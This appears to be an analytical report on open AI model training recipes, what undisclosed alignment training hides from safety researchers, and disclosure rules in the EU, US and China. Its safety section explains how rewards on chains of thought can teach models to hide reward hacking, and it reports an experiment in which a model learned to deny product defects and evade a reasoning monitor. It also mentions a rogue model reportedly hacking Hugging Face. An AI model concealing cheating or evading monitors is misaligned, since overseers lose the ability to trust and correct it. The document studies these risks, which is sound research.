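Companies now do reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than fully open projects. Reflection AI, an American start-up, spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for its open-weight model Beam, using about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 processors. The run generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks in nearly a million training environments, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). It took about 294,000 processor-days, while the 21-day extension that produced Olmo 3.1 took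 about 4,700 on 224 processors. Beam's run therefore used more than 60 times as many processor-days, and its chips were newer and faster.

Microsoft's experience is the best evidence that a company with enough resources can do without other developers' secrets. Microsoft trained the trillion-parameter model described in *MAI-Thinking-1* from scratch, using 8,000 GB200 processors for the base model. It avoided data from other companies' models, and its own model saw no reasoning chains before reinforcement learning. The model scored 97.0 on the 2025 AIME. Lambert considers the recipe closer to R1's than to DeepSeek's later ones, so a method published in January 2025 was apparently good enough to produce a very strong reasoning model in June 2026.

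The missing information might still have been useful to Microsoft. The company licensed some of its data and could hire people who had done similar work elsewhere. Its model came out 17 months after R1, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have been ready if DeepSeek had released its data and code.

Beam shows that computing power isn't sufficient either. On DeepSWE, a coding test, it scored 44.4, almost 30 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Reflection may have lacked data that DeepSeek has, experience, or a few more months of work. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

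Cost is also a barrier to checking fully public recipes. Luo and colleagues point out that a small group may have everything it needs to repeat a training run except the budget.

### People and engineering

Lambert describes modern post-training as largely about managing an organisation. A company can hire a team for each specialist model, but someone then has to keep the teams' work compatible. Ai2 kept much the same organisational structure from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks its simple recipe reflects that.

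Ai2 has also lost people who know the recipe. Lambert had left by the time of the mid-2026 conversation, which took place on Timbers's last day. Experienced staff remember which experiments failed and why a setting has the value it does, and much of that never gets into a paper. The two departures came after Olmo 3, so they can't explain why it was late, but they could easily slow a successor.

Timbers was discussing the distillation program with Ai2 colleagues and thought it would take only modest changes to their reinforcement learning code, so the program itself isn't the obstacle. According to Lambert, Ai2 hadn't yet scaled up its recipe far enough to need the program. Since then, Ai2 has worked partly on infrastructure and basic research. In October 2026 it released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models, and on November 30 it introduced Olmicro, five small models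 with at most 2.7 billion parameters each, meant for studying how abilities develop during training.

The engineering gets harder at larger sizes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into a 250-billion-parameter model, using the specialists' probabilities for every possible token. Its developers call this signal "trivial to write down and expensive to serve", and they had to solve four systems problems before they could use it, including where to put the specialists.

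A complete recipe can also fail on a different model. Lambert says that companies and non-profits ask him for post-training advice, and that he would need to spend about twenty hours a week on a recipe's details before he could give any. He thinks even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study.

AMD ran into this when Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE on the preference pairs Ai2 had published for Olmo 3, and its scores fell. The same recipe didn't lower the scores of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The team suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. They had set it for earlier stages, where each update was far larger. During preference training it kept redirecting tokens, and the first-choice expert changed for 54% of them. When the team switched the mechanism off, it changed for only 5%, and preference training improved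 the model. Ai2 had no reason to document this problem, because Olmo 3 is a dense model and has no router.

Exact replication is harder still, because following an open recipe perfectly still produces slightly different weights on different hardware, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-1B*. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a machine kept only three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. Adding the small numbers first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every operation in pretraining a small model, so that anyone can check a step exactly. Most replications aim only for comparable scores, so rounding explains little of the delay.

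### How much of the delay is secrecy?

The clearest delay from secrecy was the time outside teams spent looking for R1's missing settings. ByteDance and the Open-Reasoner-Zero team each needed about two months to match a single DeepSeek experiment. Ai2 didn't have to repeat all of that work, since both teams published their solutions long before Olmo 3 came out. By September 2026, AMD described DAPO's fixes and several others as standard. This delay was probably two or three months, and later teams don't have to repeat the search.

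Several other parts of the ten months would have taken just as long with full disclosure. Ai2 had to assemble trillions of tokens and pretrain a new base model, which took weeks even after the data was ready. It also had to fit reasoning into a procedure that a small organisation could manage, and wait for processors. DeepSeek's complete data and code might have saved Ai2 from building some of its own datasets, but Ai2 had already decided not to follow R1's stages.

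No one has tested how much of the delay comes from secrecy by having the same team build a reasoning model twice, once with a rival's full recipe and once without it. The month between Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 is a poor substitute for that test because the recipe was Ai2's own and didn't involve long reasoning.

Secrecy probably explains more of today's gap with the largest open-weight models than it did of Olmo 3's delay, because developers now withhold more of what matters. In early 2025, outsiders trying to reproduce R1 lacked its questions, its fine-tuning examples and some settings. Rebuilding DeepSeek V4 would require more than ten specialist models that outsiders don't have, along with everything used to build them. Training environments for tool use add to the problem. Xiaomi's software for automatically setting up a working copy of a code project succeeds about 70% of the time. Other teams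 could skip that work if Xiaomi released the finished environments, but they would still need a system to run them, and Xiaomi's runs more than 10,000 at once.

Secrecy hinders some developers far more than others. Microsoft could afford to build its own data and specialist models, though this took extra time and money. A university usually can't, and may have to give up on the project or train on answers copied from a finished model. Disclosure makes replication easier. AMD used Ai2's public data in every stage from mid-training onwards and added its own specialist model, trained on 24 processors. Ten months after Ai2 released the data, AMD's model slightly outscored Olmo 3 7B Think on average.

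## What does missing information about alignment training hide from safety researchers?

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's alignment training, outsiders can still test the model's behavior, but they usually can't tell what caused it. They also can't tell how far to trust the model's chain of thought, because training can lead a model to write down what it is doing or to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable, and a reader may not be able to tell the two apart.

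### Rewards that cover the reasoning

Safety researchers want to monitor chains of thought because they often contain things that final answers leave out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as the user suggesting an answer. When a hint changed the answer, a keyword search found that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers.

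Training can remove admissions of cheating from a model's chain of thought. Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times and each time cheats by writing a program that works only on the test cases. In two of the attempts, its chain of thought mentions the trick. If a reward model scores only the finished programs and wrongly accepts all four, every reward is 1, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from identical rewards. If the reward model also scores the reasoning and gives 0 to the two attempts that mention the trick, those attempts get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it. An honest attempt would also have scored 1, so this reward favours honesty and well-hidden cheating equally.

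OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the plans and still cheated at a significant rate.

A reward based only on the answer also shapes the reasoning somewhat, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote. But it doesn't directly penalize an admission in the reasoning when the answer that follows is good.

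Fine-tuning data can have a similar effect without any reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and then on documents about a monitor that would read its reasoning and could have it shut down. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model learned to make its strategy harder to see. It denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about defective products, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. Another 700 steps of training designed to make the reasoning easier to monitor made the model more honest about defects and the monitor more successful. Researchers therefore need to know about the fine-tuning data as well as the rewards to judge how far to trust a chain of thought.

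### What developers disclose about those rewards

| Model | Did reward models score the chain of thought? | Other training that shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes for harmlessness, no for helpfulness | A reward for using the right language; fine-tuning on readable examples |
| MiniMax-M1 | Almost certainly | Fine-tuning on long chains of thought |
| Qwen3 | Unclear | A filter against guesswork and incoherent reasoning in the first examples |
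| GLM-4.5 | Unclear | Separate specialists for reasoning, chat and tool use, distilled into one model |
| Kimi K2 | Unclear | A penalty for length |
| GLM-5 | Unclear | Distillation from models saved after earlier stages |
| gpt-oss | No direct pressure, according to OpenAI | Undisclosed |

DeepSeek is unusually clear about R1's alignment training. In the last of four training stages, one reward model scored only the final answer for helpfulness, and another scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

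Scoring the reasoning is sensible because anyone who runs R1 can read its chain of thought, and instructions for making explosives are as dangerous there as in the answer. But a reward model that penalizes dangerous instructions might also penalize R1 for openly stating a harmful plan. Without the labelled responses or the reward model, outsiders can't check whether this one did. Any such pressure was probably brief, because DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. It found that longer training with them could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

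MiniMax had more trouble with this kind of exploitation. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company describes using a reward model on 25,000 general prompts, alongside more than 130,000 prompts with answers that a program could check. The reward model scored longer responses higher, whether or not the reasoning was better. Attempts to fix this before training often failed, so MiniMax watched for padding during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever it found any. MiniMax doesn't explicitly say that the reward model received the chain of thought, but it almost certainly did, because the company presents the problem as one of judging long chains of thought. A preference for reassuring reasoning would be much harder to spot than a preference for length, which is easy to measure, and MiniMax doesn't mention looking for one.

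The other 2025 reports are less informative. Alibaba describes a final round of reinforcement learning for Qwen3, covering about 20 kinds of task, but doesn't specify whether the preference rewards covered the reasoning. Zhipu doesn't specify this for GLM-4.5's specialists either. Moonshot describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in *Kimi K2* (2025), but it is unclear whether the model that judged the responses saw any reasoning. This matters less for K2 because it writes at most a paragraph of reasoning.

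Zhipu's next report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives more detail about rewards. For general training, the company combined fixed rules, reward models that produce a score, and language models that evaluate a response. The report says that the reward models are easier to exploit and the language models are less consistent. It also gives three aims: basic correctness, "emotional intelligence", and quality at particular tasks such as writing and translation. But its account of this stage still doesn't specify whether any of the scorers received the chain of thought. Nor does it list refusing harmful requests as an aim, so outsiders can't tell from this account how GLM-5 learned what to refuse.

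Distillation between a developer's own models makes the question harder to answer. In GLM-5's final stage, teachers saved from earlier stages scored the student's text token by token. If a teacher had learned to write sanitised reasoning, the student could learn to do the same, even though that stage used no reward model. For DeepSeek V4, an outsider would need to know how DeepSeek rewarded each specialist teacher. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page lists both the collection method and the labelling method for DeepSeek's training data as "Undisclosed".

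Even without releasing a recipe, a developer can say whether it put direct optimisation pressure on a model's chain of thought. OpenAI kept the training data and code for gpt-oss private but stated in the model card that it had applied no such pressure. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for this, whereas they can check Olmo 3's training code to see what text the scoring model received.

### Comparing recipes by how the models behave

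Researchers can also compare finished models to try to work out which recipes preserve good behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with five ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of the reasoning models, three had been fine-tuned on worked reasoning, three had been trained with reinforcement learning, and four had been distilled from R1 by DeepSeek. The table gives average percentages for each group.

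| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing a toxic text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| The same, when told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to make those judgements | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
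| Refusals to answer questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

The moral questions were harmless, such as whether it was wrong to tell a frightened little brother that the dentist would hurt, so refusing to answer them was a mistake. Refusing was the right response to questions about events after the model's training.

Every group did worse than the instruction-tuned models on several measures, though distillation improved privacy. When the prompt contained examples of refusing to reveal personal details, the distilled models leaked such details 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the instruction-tuned models and 82.7% for the fine-tuned ones.

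Kini and colleagues' headline figures are more alarming, with safety falling from 80% to 20% and privacy protection from 77.6% to 17.3%. But the safety figure comes from distilled models and the privacy figure from fine-tuned ones, so no single recipe produced both declines. The privacy figure also leaves out the recipe that helped. The moral test seems to have a scoring problem too. The fine-tuned models' correct judgements and refusals add up to more than 100%, so some responses must have counted as both.

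The study is decent evidence that reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters often behave worse than ordinary ones. It is much weaker evidence about which training method is responsible, because the groups differ in several ways.

The fine-tuned models, all from the s1 project, and DeepSeek's distilled models both learned by imitating R1's answers. The large gaps between them must therefore come from something else, such as the starting models, the content of the data or the amount of it (DeepSeek used about 800 times as many examples). The distilled models might have done better because DeepSeek's examples included polite refusals and other good behaviour, but outsiders can't check this. DeepSeek also started from base models and mathematics models, so the distilled models had no alignment from instruction tuning to lose.

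The reinforcement learning group is just as mixed. One of its models, DeepScaleR, is a DeepSeek distilled model with reinforcement learning added, so either the distillation or the reinforcement learning could have caused its faults. The other two are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in several stages, including distillation from larger models to smaller ones, and did not release the data for any of them.

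Kini and colleagues suggest that the common cause is drift away from the instruction-tuned model, which they measure with the KL divergence. For a prompt x, a chain of thought z and an answer y, the total drift is

KL(π(z, y | x) ‖ π_ref(z, y | x)) = KL(π(z | x) ‖ π_ref(z | x)) + E_z[ KL(π(y | x, z) ‖ π_ref(y | x, z)) ]

The first term on the right measures how much the reasoning has changed, and the second measures how much the answer has changed for a given chain of thought. A model can therefore change a lot through its reasoning alone.

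On questions about current events, the drift was 8.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, 12.3 for a distilled one and 294.3 for a fine-tuned one, which fits the fine-tuned group's poor results. On neutral toxicity prompts, however, the distilled model drifted slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346), although the distilled group was much less toxic. Long responses also inflate the measure, because an average difference of 0.05 per token adds up to 15 over 300 tokens and 350 over 7,000. Drift may be a useful warning, but it can't replace knowing what was in the training data.

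Young's results are hard to explain for the same reason. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so in only 39.7%. Young found that training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did. But the study describes both models' training only as "RL", which can't explain the 50-point gap. (Young also lists Seed's size as undisclosed, which suggests that its weights aren't public.) Some of the variation between studies comes from how responses are scored, since three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

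Missing details also make it harder to evaluate safety methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) discusses removing dangerous material from training text. Some researchers have found that this greatly reduces a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, while others found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers' model cards often omit how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so the results are hard to compare precisely.

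With a fully open model, researchers can test what causes its safety behavior. Anyone with enough computing power could remove the safety prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, repeat the training and measure how much the model's safety score depended on them.

### Rules without weights, and weights without rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how they want their models to behave (OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution) but keep the weights of their main models private. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu release weights but no comparable document.

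Published rules give outsiders a standard to test against. If a model breaks one, something has probably gone wrong, either in the training or in the rule itself. A strange response from a model without published rules is harder to interpret. Suppose an open-weight model declines a harmless question about a political leader. The developer may have trained it to do so, the model may have learned to do so from another model's answers, or a filter meant for abusive questions may have been too broad. A researcher who wants to measure how well the training worked has to guess which responses the developer wanted.

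OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, but it doesn't show how the company trained them to do so, or whether the training worked. Researchers who have only the Model Spec can test OpenAI's closed models through its service, but they can't look inside them for the cause of a failure, retrain them, or compare versions from before and after alignment training. With open weights, researchers can at least do the first two.

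The smaller Apertus 1.5 model comes with weights and a published charter. Because its developers also released saved models from each training stage, researchers can check whether the stage based on the charter made the model follow it more closely.

### What can outsiders recover from the weights?

Outsiders can recover some post-training data from a model's weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that post-trained models will reproduce text very close to the examples they learned from. The paper uses "alignment" broadly, to include mathematics. Most of the matches weren't word for word. For example, Ai2's OLMo 2 13B produced an arithmetic problem from its training data with the same question, working and correct answer, but different wrong options. Barbero and colleagues estimate that a search for near-exact text would have found at most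 a tenth of what they recovered.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 recovered examples and compared it with a copy trained on the original data:

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

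The recovered data worked nearly as well on most of the eight tests, but much worse for following instructions. None of the tests measured whether the model would refuse a harmful request, so the experiment doesn't show that outsiders could recover alignment training in the narrow sense.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered training questions from a 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, some of them word for word. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and doesn't directly train it to write the questions. Yet the training had made the model about a million times more likely to produce some of the questions. In a separate test, they trained one model on Open-Reasoner-Zero's questions and another on questions recovered from the first model. The two did about equally well on four mathematics tests.

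The study used models whose original training data is public, so that generated text could be checked against it. A researcher who generated similar text from Qwen3 or Kimi would have no original data to compare it with, and so couldn't tell a real training example from a plausible invention. Models were also more likely to reproduce examples that appeared in many versions, so a rare but important safety example could easily be missing from the generated text.

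Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes one that ranks the tokens that matter most to what the fine-tuned model has learned. Researchers used another, described in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), to recover specific facts they had deliberately implanted. They also found a fictional person they hadn't meant to include. The language model that wrote the training data had repeatedly invented the same character. Safety researchers would want to find accidents like this in a leading open-weight model. But these were narrow fine-tunes, far simpler than a full post-training run, and the comparison requires the starting model, which Alibaba hasn't released for Qwen3 32B.

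Some methods are designed to recover only a rough outline of the data. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to use a model's weights to estimate the share of its fine-tuning data devoted to each subject, and tests it on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) addresses an even simpler problem, identifying the one subject that a small add-on to a model was trained on.

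Recovering every training prompt and answer still wouldn't reveal the reward rules. A model can reproduce some of its training text almost word for word, but a reward only makes some responses more likely than others, and different rewards can have similar effects. If a model's chains of thought never mention a harmful plan, an outsider can't currently tell from the weights whether the model makes no such plans or has learned not to write them down.

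## What do laws and public policy require developers to disclose?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to publish its post-training recipe. The EU requires a public summary of the training data. It also requires developers to tell regulators, on request, how they trained a model, but exempts most models released under an open licence. American state laws mostly require data summaries and safety plans. China's latest proposal does cover training methods, but as technology that may need an export licence.

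### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of "general-purpose" models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from the same month, left the article unchanged. A developer must:

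- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give it to regulators on request;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Only the first duty directly covers training methods. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. That last item should cover reward rules, at least in general terms.

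The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out these requirements in a *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends 400 words on the stages of training and 200 on why the developer made its main choices. Its sample answer has one sentence on post-training, which describes a model trained for ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. The recommended lengths for all the answers on the training process and data total about 2,000 words. A developer could complete the form and still tell regulators less about its methods than DeepSeek published in the supplement to its *Nature* paper.

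Few people would see the completed form, and none of it goes to the public. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gets it only on request, and must state a legal basis and purpose and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities request it through the AI Office, and all of these bodies must protect trade secrets. Companies building on the model learn how the developer cleaned and processed its data, but do not receive the description of the training stages.

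**The open-licence waiver** removes the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, so some models that people call open don't qualify. But the developer doesn't have to release any training data or code. inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises this definition as minimalist because it doesn't guarantee access to the data or a practical way to replicate the model.

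Oddly, the developer of an open-weight model can owe regulators less information about its post-training than the developer of an equally capable closed model. Releasing the weights gives outsiders a lot, but it is a poor substitute for disclosing how the model was post-trained.

The copyright policy and public summary remain compulsory because, according to the Act's preamble, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data used for training or fine-tuning.

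**The waiver does not cover models with "systemic risk".** The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can add smaller models. Developers of these models must also document "alignment and fine-tuning" in detail, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring an alignment recipe. The code's safety chapter calls for them to give the AI Office a specification of the model's intended behavior.

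The largest training runs for released Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is about twice the threshold, so those models would lose the waiver. Their developers would have to give additional documentation to officials, but still not to outside researchers.

The July amendments also ban AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the developer has taken adequate precautions. The preamble lists "refusal training" and data cleaning among the possible precautions. A developer may therefore need to do some alignment training to sell a system legally in the EU, but the preamble doesn't call for developers to publish how they did it.

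### What the public would learn about one model

Suppose a company releases a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters under the MIT licence and publishes none of its post-training data. It trained the model on 6 trillion tokens, and the dice problem was one of 30,000 mathematics prompts it used for reinforcement learning. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

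That is about an eighth of the systemic-risk threshold. Reinforcement learning would raise the total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold, so the company gets the waiver.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the company must publish. The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but in little detail. The table shows who would learn what, and its last column shows what would change if the model were closed and the AI Office asked for its documentation.

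| Information | Public | AI Office, if the model were closed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | A range: 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | To two significant figures |
| Websites the company crawled | The largest 10% of domains | The same, plus how it selected the data |
| Another company's model that wrote the reasoning chains | Its name | Its name and the method |
| Order of the training stages | No | A general description |
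| What the rewards were for | No | A general description |
| The dice problem and its reference answer | No | No |
| The program that checked answers | No | No |

The AI Office could demand more, including source code, in a formal evaluation of the model.

Under the template, developers name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type that they used. If the 30,000 prompts averaged 100 tokens, they would total 3 million tokens. For a company that used even 1 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 30 billion, which is 10,000 times larger. The rule suits pretraining data, where size is a reasonable guide to importance, but it works badly for post-training, where s1 changed a model's behaviour with a thousand examples.

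The line about synthetic data would probably be the most informative for anyone studying post-training, because it would show which model generated the data. But a developer that had broken Anthropic's terms by training on Claude's answers would have a strong reason to leave Claude out, and a regulator would have trouble catching the omission.

### State laws in the US

Four state laws come closest to requiring disclosure about training. The table gives their status in December 2026.

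| Law | Status | What developers must disclose | Does it reach post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | A public summary of training datasets | The data, but not the methods |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, serious incidents | Only indirectly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | Only indirectly |
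| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | An auditor might see some of it |

AB 2013, California's training-data transparency law, is the disclosure law most likely to cover post-training, because it defines training to include fine-tuning and has no exemption for open models. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them.

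The law also requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. Explaining the data's purpose is optional. A company could fine-tune on a million reasoning chains from another model and report only that it used synthetic data.

Thinking Machines's data document for Inkling seems intended to comply with this law, but it doesn't name Kimi K2.5. The company disclosed Kimi's role only in its launch announcement, and not because of the law.

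SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of these risks. A company might mention refusal training among its safeguards, but it doesn't have to explain how the training worked, and it can redact trade secrets.

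SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but it does not require developers to describe their post-training. The threshold also excludes many of the models relevant to this report. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached it by October 20, 2026. The largest Chinese open-weight models used enough compute to lose the EU's waiver, but only a fifth of the amount at which SB 53 would apply.

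New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Many smaller developers of open-weight models would presumably fall below the revenue threshold, even if their models were large enough to be covered.

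Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). To check whether a company did the safety work it promised, an auditor may need to examine its alignment training. That could let someone outside the company see the recipe, but it wouldn't let researchers repeat the training.

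### The federal debate over Chinese weights

The 2026 debate in Washington was about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese open-weight models at all. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the administration was weighing sanctions. On July 22, more than 200 start-ups wrote to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose an outright ban. They argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken American start-ups and give the largest AI companies a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

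Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and others issued the industry letter. Early reports counted about two dozen signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* noted that OpenAI had signed with little publicity. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control weights after releasing them and modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

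A recent incident supported that argument. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Hugging Face said that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked it, the company had to use a Chinese open model for its defence because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

The letter also defended distillation as a common technique and asked lawmakers to address unlawful copying through narrower rules. On transparency, it argued that open weights let many researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Open weights do make this possible, but researchers who find a weakness often can't tell which part of the training caused it. None of the arguments in Xinhua's account concerns training data or reward rules. Demanding their release would have been awkward for several signatories, since Meta and OpenAI keep theirs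 private.

Congress hasn't filled this gap in disclosure requirements. After the attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, which would be very hard to apply to weights that people have already downloaded. Three larger proposals would create a federal regulator for frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might learn a good deal about post-training, but as in Illinois, the information would go to inspectors rather than the public.

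The administration has also said it wants more American open models. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-source and open-weight models and proposed giving researchers better access to computing power. A company could follow that advice by releasing only a model's weights.

### Paying for openness

Governments have had more success getting complete recipes by funding open models than by requiring disclosure. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded Ai2 $75 million to build fully open models for scientific research, and Nvidia contributed another $77 million. Full release is part of the project's purpose, so the funders don't have to force a company to reveal trade secrets. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to contribute, because researchers who train open models need its chips.

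Switzerland has done much the same with Apertus, through two public universities and the national supercomputing centre. The first version, released in 2025, came with its data, its code and the public summary of training data that the EU requires. An outsider who has the training data doesn't need the summary, but it shows that a fully open developer can meet the EU's requirements while disclosing little extra.

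This policy gives researchers models on which they can test what post-training does, but it doesn't cover the models most people use. Funding Ai2 doesn't reveal how Alibaba trained Qwen, and $152 million over several years is small compared with the budgets of the largest AI companies.

### China's policy on open releases

China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services let officials find out more about post-training than the public can. During an inspection, a company must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. The labelling rules, which the company doesn't have to publish, are an important part of alignment training because they tell annotators which answers to prefer or reject.

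Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness with security and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment to continued open-weight releases, but he also demanded security and control. Earlier that month, officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

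On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. For large models, the draft covers more than the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, lists key checkpoints, source code and methods for optimising training among the "core technologies" that would need a licence. The firm warns that companies could need a licence even to send one of these items abroad without the complete model. Much of a post-training recipe would fall into these categories.

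A model's core technology would be subject to the rule if the model met any one of three tests:

- **Training compute:** at least 10²⁶ operations, the same level as in SB 53.
- **Size:** at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models this large, including Kimi K3.
- **Rank:** a place in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft doesn't name a ranking, so this test could catch many models.

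A separate entry would require licences for models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. One exception covers models whose training set contained no more than 0.1% such data, or 30 billion tokens out of 30 trillion, provided the developer also meets several safety conditions. A company would need a good record of its own data to claim the exception, but it would show that record to the government.

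The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for an automatic licence, which the Commerce Ministry says would be issued almost as soon as a company applied, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Using a Chinese model through its developer's online service wouldn't count as an export.

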